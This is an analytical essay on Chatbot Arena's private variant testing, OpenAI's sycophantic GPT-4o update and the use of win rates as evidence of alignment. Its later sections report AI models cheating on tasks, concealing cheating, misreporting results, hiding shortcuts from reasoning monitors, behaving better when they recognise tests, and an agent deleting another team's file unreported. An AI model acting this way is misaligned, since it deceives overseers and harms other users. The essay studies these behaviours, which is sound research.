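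Singh and colleagues tested this by entering the same Cohere model twice without telling the arena's team. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four models between them. They also entered two versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlap, so their scores are consistent with equal performance. This is correct, since the margins were about 21 points either way and two equal models with such margins would often differ by 17 points. But the reply doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who can publish the higher score and discard the lower one benefits from this kind of variation.

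The two sides also disagreed about how large the gain can be. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with an average rating of 1200. In the text they report a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, but in a summary box they give about 100 points from testing ten. Arena replied that the researchers had drawn the scores in the original plot from a bell curve whose width they chose, and that this width determined the result. Arena's own simulation gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 points in the table. Ties would lower the table's figure a little.

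Variants can differ in their ratings by chance or because voters really prefer some of them. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note apparently from the arena's team, points out that the disagreement arises mainly because the simulation by Singh and colleagues combined the two. The note argues that only chance is a problem, since helping developers pick the best model "is part of a benchmark's job".

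The argument is sound if the variants that voters prefer are also better in the ways that matter. But variants of one model have nearly the same knowledge, so they may differ mostly in style. In the earlier invented example of fine-tuned versions of one base model, capability had a standard deviation of 1 point and style of 8. Even with no measurement error, the best-scoring of 27 such variants would be about 16 points ahead of the average one. Capability would account for a quarter of a point of that lead, and style for the rest. Voters would prefer the winner, and more votes would only confirm that preference. Arena could count this as a "substantial" improvement, but someone who wanted a more capable or more honest model would see almost no improvement.

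Nobody outside the companies can say how much Meta gained by selection, because Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private variants' scores. Luck alone probably can't explain the gap between second place and 32nd, since 13 points of luck would typically move a model only a few places. In Singh and colleagues' tests, 17 points covered four places and 38 points covered nine.

### Access to the arena's prompts

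A developer that tests more variants also sees more of the prompts that visitors write. Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can keep every prompt the arena sends, but if another company hosts the model, the developer often has to rely on public data or ask for a fifth of the data involving its models.

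Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles. The highest figure for Reka, a small startup, was 3.3%. Arena says it shows the best models more often, whichever company made them, to improve visitors' experience.

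Arena also disputed the share for open models, saying it was 40.9% in its official statistics and 8.8% in the paper. Most of the gap arises because Singh and colleagues list fully open-source models, at 8.9%, separately from open-weight ones. The two categories add up to 38.6%.

Old prompts are useful because visitors often ask the same things. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025. To test how much such data might help, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, varying only the share of training data that came from arena battles. GPT-4o then compared the copies' answers to Arena-Hard's 500 prompts with those of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model.

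| Share of arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 26.4 percentage points, a relative gain of 112%. Arena objected that the gain was on Arena-Hard, not in the arena. The objection is fair, since nobody voted on these three models. But Arena-Hard's prompts come from arena visitors, and its developers promoted it for matching the arena's ranking, so the result gives reason to expect some gain in the arena too, though of unknown size.

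MMLU scores fell slightly, so the extra wins didn't come from broader knowledge. Singh and colleagues suggest that the models may have overfitted to the arena, learning its peculiarities instead of general skills. Training on real requests may instead have made the models better at answering them, which developers should want and MMLU wouldn't show.

A test on requests from other people could distinguish these explanations. The arena's requests are unusual in some ways. The site limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which excludes most long documents. In one released sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mention *Star Trek* and none mentions Chaucer.

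### Changes to the rules

Singh and colleagues described private testing of many variants as an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. Arena answered that it had published its policy in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as Arena's system could handle. It added that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, more than it had for companies such as OpenAI or xAI.

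The published rules partly support both sides. The March 2024 version, from LMSYS, allows private tests of unreleased models, but its instructions don't mention testing several variants at once. A later version, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, adds a sentence allowing every developer to do so. Developers who had read only the first version could easily have missed the opportunity.

In its first response to the paper, the arena's team stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases, so companies can't simply report their highest score. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog on AI, was disappointed that the response didn't address what he saw as the main problem. A company can see the scores before it decides which model to release, so it can pick the model with the highest score and have that score published.

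In its fuller reply, Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. This is only a partial remedy, because fresh votes dilute the luck in the old ones without removing it. If a model starts with 3,000 lucky votes worth 13 extra points and all votes count equally, 2,000 fresh votes reduce the excess to about 8 points. Reducing it to about one point takes 27,000. Counting only the votes cast after release would remove the excess at once.

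The team had also promised to update its policies after the Llama 4 episode, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). The 30 April 2026 version of Arena's rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, covers that case. A developer that wants a leaderboard score before a model's public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

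The same rules still allow a developer to test many variants. Under them, Arena marks a released model's score as preliminary until it has "enough" fresh votes, without specifying how many. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit how many variants each developer could test at once, perhaps to three. The rules include neither, so readers of the leaderboard still can't tell whether a score belongs to a developer's only attempt or to the best of 27.

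Arena now has a financial interest in this kind of testing. It had no commercial product when it replied to the paper, but in September 2025 it began selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other companies. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that its annualised revenue had reached $100 million by June 2026. In October it raised money at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Pulse 2.0's *LMArena* lists OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies that use Arena's evaluations to refine their models.

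None of this shows that Arena favours its customers in the rankings, and the company publishes its ranking software and some of its data so that others can check. But a company that earns money by helping developers appeal to voters has less reason to restrict how they do it. Before it had anything to sell, LMArena called it "a positive thing" when testing and data help models optimise for people's preferences.

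### User approval and the GPT-4o update

In the same month, OpenAI had trouble with training on users' approval, though no leaderboard was involved. ChatGPT lets users mark an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI used these ratings to train an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's flagship model. Unlike an arena visitor, a ChatGPT user usually rates one answer at a time and knows which product it came from.

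OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025. According to the company's own description, which lennxa reproduces in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the model tried to please users by flattering them and also by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". OpenAI said this could raise safety concerns, including about users' mental health. It first changed the model's standing instructions as a temporary fix, then began withdrawing the update three days after release.

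OpenAI first explained, in a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In a longer account on 2 May, it said the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks. OpenAI still considered this signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But according to passages quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the changes weakened the influence of the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

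The update had passed most of OpenAI's tests. The newsletter Interconnects lists what the company checked before a release:

- **Offline evaluations**, including exam-style tests of capability such as GPQA.
- **Expert testing**, in which experienced staff talk to the model and look for odd behaviour.
- **Safety evaluations** in high-risk areas.
- **A/B tests**, in which a small group of real users gets the new version and OpenAI compares how long they use it and how often they give a thumbs-up.

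OpenAI wrote that the offline evaluations generally looked good and that the A/B tests seemed to show that users liked the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about the change in tone and style. Their testing didn't explicitly cover sycophancy, however, and OpenAI had no evaluation that tracked it before release, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company released the model because of the positive signals from users. FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025) quotes OpenAI's later verdict that this was "the wrong call".

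Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the experts. The A/B tests were a particularly weak check on this update because OpenAI had trained the model to earn thumbs-up marks and then used the same marks to test it. The tests would have detected a model that failed to please users, but not one that pleased them by flattery. Papers that train and test with GPT-4 have the same problem, except that the judge is GPT-4 instead of human users.

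In Naveed and Fain's later experiments, participants rated the deliberately sycophantic versions of a model about the same as the ordinary one, so the episode doesn't show that users always reward flattery. OpenAI's explanation also depends on the balance between two reward signals, so the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down data might have done little harm if OpenAI had given it less weight.

The arena might not have given a clear warning either. People usually vote after a short conversation, so a model that encourages someone's anger or doubts over weeks would have little chance to do so before the vote.

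## How the usage changed what counts as alignment progress

If a win rate counts as a measure of alignment, researchers can present a training method as an advance in alignment without testing whether the model is honest or safe, or whether it cheats when cheating would let it succeed. This lowers the amount of evidence a paper needs, but it doesn't mean that the methods are useless or that anyone stopped studying honesty because of AlpacaEval.

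### Four papers and their tests

Four papers on preference optimisation show the pattern:

| Paper | How it describes the goal or result | Tests it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues (2024) | aligning models with "human values and intentions" | AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench |
| Li and colleagues (2025) | "more robust and human-aligned LLMs" | win rates and length-controlled scores |
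| Oi and colleagues (2026) | aligning models "with human preferences" | two maths tests, then AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench |
| Lee and colleagues (2026) | "broad alignment improvements" | MT-Bench, Evol-Instruct, AlpacaEval |

None of these tests scores honesty or safety. Lee and colleagues make the strongest claim. Their improvements are broad in that they appear with several models, training methods and sets of prompts, but Lee and colleagues measure only a model judge's assessment of chat answers.

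Oi and colleagues conclude from their chat scores only that the method produces more preferred answers, so they are unlikely to mislead anyone about safety. Their limitations section covers the mathematics and the computation required, and in a short statement on wider impact they write that no consequence for society needs highlighting.

Some researchers test more than this. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, for example, also measured accuracy. Four papers can't show which practice is more common.

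Evaluating a model only on chat benchmarks can hide a loss in safety. In the SOS-Bench experiments, ORPO lowered the model's safety score, but chat benchmarks alone would have made it look like a plain improvement.

The choice of tests also affects which methods researchers develop. Suppose someone trains a model to admit when it is unsure. On 100 of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, its answers become more honest but a little less impressive, and the judge's probability of preferring them falls from 0.5 to 0.4, which lowers the win rate by 1.2 points. Oi and colleagues' new method beats SimPO by 1.1 points in length-controlled win rate, so a loss of that size would put it behind. A researcher who reports only preference scores has a reason to drop the more honest version.

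Measurement theorists call this a question of consequential validity, which concerns the effects of using a measure. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that benchmarks steer the whole field by influencing "which research space receives attention and funding".

### Displacement or renaming

On a more charitable reading, two research communities use the same word for different things, and the engineers who improve chat models never meant to solve the safety researchers' problem. "Alignment" in a post-training paper is then a technical term, and the only harm is some confusion among outsiders.

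Safety research did grow during the same years. HarmBench, released in 2024, tests whether models comply with disguised harmful requests, and MASK, released in 2025, tests whether models lie under pressure. The shared chat benchmarks also made methods easier to compare. Oi and colleagues could compare their method with two older ones on the same three tests, which would have been much harder if every team had used its own measure.

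These are good points, but comparability doesn't depend on the label. The same three benchmarks would be just as useful for comparing methods under the name "instruction-following", which is what Meng and colleagues called them. One excuse for leaving out tests of honesty and safety has also weakened. A small team had few ready-made tests to run in 2023, but by 2026 it had several, including HarmBench and MASK.

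It is much harder to show that preference scores displaced other work. If the share of papers on aligning language models that test honesty or safety fell, the entire fall could come from engineers adopting the word "alignment". Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 of 40 such papers included these tests in 2022 and 200 of 1,000 did in 2026. The share would have fallen from 75% to 20%, while the number of papers with these tests rose almost sevenfold. Real counts of the same kind would have the same ambiguity.

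Researchers could get better evidence by checking whether teams that once tested honesty stopped doing so after AlpacaEval appeared, or by asking authors why they chose their benchmarks and what reviewers requested. They could also count how often safety researchers and policymakers cite win rates as evidence about safety. If such citations are common, the label has misled people whose decisions matter, but if they are rare, safety researchers and the people who report win rates are probably just using "alignment" to mean different things.

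Chehbouni and colleagues argue that benchmarks in general steer research, but they don't measure this effect in alignment research. It is clear from the papers themselves that gains in win rate came to be called alignment progress. Given the incentives, it is plausible that this displaced other alignment work, but no one has proven it.

### What developers and auditors now report

AI companies and outside testers increasingly use "alignment" to mean how a model behaves while it works. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) describes evidence from fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour, but not from users' choices between two answers.

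OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for two models released in November, has a section on "blocker deception". A model does this if, for example, it can't find a file it needs and hands in the work without saying so. When OpenAI announced the models, it said that in two tests they had failed to mention such obstacles more often than their predecessor had. A user who judged the work by its appearance could easily prefer the version that didn't mention the obstacle.

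The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly forbid. AISI didn't prompt any model to cheat, but Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat at least sometimes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When questioned afterwards, the models often didn't disclose the cheating.

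The institute also tests for sabotage. In *UK AISI ALIGNMENT EVALUATION CASE-STUDY*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company and looked for attempts to undermine safety research. They separately examined whether the models could tell such a test from real use.

The security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of results like these, on 1 December 2026. It covers 17 benchmarks, including one for "reward hacking", in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The person who asked for more space got it, and might well have given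 the agent a thumbs-up.

### Gemini 4 Neon and Claude Fable 5.2

A model can score higher than another on preference and do worse on a test of cheating. In IT之家's list of arena ratings for 16 to 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Neon has 1513 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has 1503. In Gray Swan's test, Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, about twice the 4.1% rate that Faisal gives for Fable 5.2.

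But neither gap is large compared with its uncertainty. A 10-point lead gives a model an expected win rate of 51.4%. Each rating has a margin of error of 9 points either way, so the gap has a margin of about 13.

Gray Swan's test has 25 scenarios, and Faisal reports five repeats of each variant. If that means 125 runs per model, Neon cheated in about ten and Fable 5.2 in about five. Their 3.9-point gap would then have a standard error of about 3.0 points, so two equally honest models could easily differ by this much. Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%, the same as Fable 5.2, has an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

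The reasoning settings may not match either. Developers let users choose how much a model reasons before it answers, and the arena rated Neon at "High" and Fable 5.2 at "Max". According to PyTorchKR's *Google, Gemini 4 Neon 출시* (2026), "high" is Neon's default, and a higher setting raises its score on a capability index from 59.6 to 61. Gray Swan's overview page doesn't list the setting for either model, so the cheating rates might describe versions that behave differently from the ones visitors voted on.

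Even if both gaps are real, one pair of models shows only that the two measures can rank models differently. In the same sources, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a smaller Google model, had an arena rating of 1490, lower than Fable 5.2's, and cheated far more, in 18.6% of runs. Anyone who looked only at that pair might conclude that voters prefer models that don't cheat.

Estimating the correlation would require matching arena ratings with cheating rates for all 20 models in Gray Swan's test, at the same settings. With only 20 models, the measured correlation could easily fall anywhere between −0.44 and 0.44 even if the true one were zero. The models also differ in capability and developer, and either could affect both measures.

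The order of these two models changes with the task, even within Arena's leaderboards. For building web pages, Fable 5.2 came first with a score of 1824 and Neon sixth with 1765, a gap that corresponds to a 58% win rate for Fable 5.2 against Neon. Fable 5.2 also came first on the leaderboard for agents, where Neon was third. So Neon's lead in ordinary chat doesn't mean that users prefer it in general, let alone that it is better aligned.

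### Ten named failures

A paper from August 2026 shows what a different standard of progress might look like. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents invent training methods to correct problems in small open models. They split alignment into ten failures and defined each by something a model does:

| Failure | What the model does |
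|---|---|
| Sycophancy | gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | complies with a harmful request disguised to get past its refusals |
| Prompt injection | obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing |
| Power seeking | acts harmfully or secretly to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | says something under pressure that it knows to be false |
| Hallucination | makes claims that the source it was given doesn't support |
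| Social bias | lets a person's demographic group determine what it writes |
| Privacy violation | reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | answers confidently about things it doesn't know |

On several of these, the user may at first prefer the answer that fails. The visitor who chose the confident answer about cake pans may have rewarded a model for hiding uncertainty.

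For each failure, Chen and colleagues chose three to five benchmarks for the agents to try to improve on, and validated each one before including it. The benchmarks come from different sources and test for the failure in different ways. The jailbreak set, for instance, disguises requests by adding a string of characters, setting up a role-play or rewording them, so a model that learned to refuse only the role-play requests would fail on the other two kinds.

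They score each benchmark by how much of the remaining gap the training closes:

closed fraction = (trained model's score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

If a model resists false beliefs 60% of the time before training and 80% afterwards, training has closed 0.2/0.4, or 0.5, of the gap to a perfect score. The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions across benchmarks. If a method closes 0.9 of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 0.6 but the geometric mean is zero, so a method scores above zero only if it improves every benchmark in the set.

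A method also has to get through several other checks:

- **Capability.** Chen and colleagues disqualify a method if the model becomes clearly worse at exam questions, school maths or following precise instructions.
- **A hidden benchmark.** The agents never see one further test of the same failure, which shows whether the improvement carries over.
- **Open-ended audits.** A program called Petri puts the model through simulated conversations designed to provoke the failure. The researchers didn't use these results to choose a method.
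- **Larger models.** They repeat the training on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times the size.

The leading method for each of the ten failures beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and audit results improved for almost every failure. But when the agents tried to improve on only one benchmark, the result didn't generalise. This is a reason for caution about papers that report several chat benchmarks as separate evidence of alignment, because a method that exploits a model judge's biases can raise all the scores at once.

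In a further experiment by Chen and colleagues, a model trained with only about 2,400 examples came close to the alignment scores of the released Claude Opus 4.8. They note that they measured only the ten failures, so the finding doesn't directly apply to overall alignment. Their claim is narrower than "broad alignment improvements", although they tested many more kinds of conduct.

The standard's capability check can still miss a loss in capability, because it disqualifies a method only if the trained model's confidence interval lies entirely below the original's. If each interval extends two points either way, a model can lose almost four points and pass. The models in the SOS-Bench experiments that lost one to two points in world knowledge would probably have passed too.

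The scores also reward luck and cheating. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the figure they report for each failure is somewhat too high, because it is the best of about 150 scored methods. They excluded 2.4% of the agents' 1,601 runs for cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by luck, much as a company might enter the same model in the arena several times. Others built training data to imitate the benchmark.

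### Problems with behavioural tests

Here too, a model judge often has to detect the bad behaviour. UK AISI used a language model to check each run for cheating, and it treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because that monitor can miss cases. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm each case of successful cheating in its own analysis, but it warns that the figures show what its tool detected and aren't absolute claims about any model.

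People can miss cheating too. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes checking runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating. Fable 5.2's explanations were so convincing that the grader seemed to be wrong, but a closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants a specific opportunity to cheat in each task, so a program can detect whether the model took it without a judge. But this method finds only the kinds of cheating that someone thought to plant.

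When an honesty test detects a lie, that is direct evidence about the model's honesty, even if the test has other faults. A low rate of detected lies is much weaker evidence, because the test may have missed some. On AlpacaEval, even a lie raises the model's score if it wins its comparison.

Comparing models is another difficulty. In its audits, Anthropic found that models failed at different rates, but cautioned that some of the difference might come from not having found the set-up most likely to make each model fail. The ranking also changes with the kind of failure. Faisal reports that Google's newest models cheated more than the leaders in Gray Swan's tests but were among the best at resisting prompt injection. Averaging the two results into a single "alignment" score would hide this difference.

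Many of the tests also depend on the companies being tested. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for the independent research group METR, was based only on Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication or redact any part. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers, so it has a conflict of interest similar to Arena's.

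Developers can train for these tests as well. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training just taught the models to game them. Keeping test items private, as Gray Swan does, helps against memorised answers, but not against a model that has learned to hide the behaviour being tested.

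Something like this happened by accident at Google. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, which would have looked like progress to anyone relying on the written reasoning, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

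The most serious problem is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. peralice gave Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, which it took in 34% of runs. Adding one line that said the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour lowered the rate to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment with one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

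If Fable 5.2 often recognises tests without being told, its 4.1% in Gray Swan's results could be too low. Suppose a model cheats on 10% of the tasks it thinks are real and 1% of those it thinks are tests, and it recognises two thirds of tests. Its measured rate would be 4%. A model that cheats on 8% of tasks, whether or not they are tests, would look twice as bad, although it would cheat less in real work.

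Developers now look for signs that a model knows it is being tested. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on models that recognise tests or deliberately underperform on them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing it was being tested, and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Looking for these signs isn't a full solution, because a model can suspect a test without writing that it does.

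Believing that a situation is a test can also make a model behave worse. In several cybersecurity exercises, Claude models were told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real companies' systems. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Its first search of the records missed one of the four incidents, and it later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.
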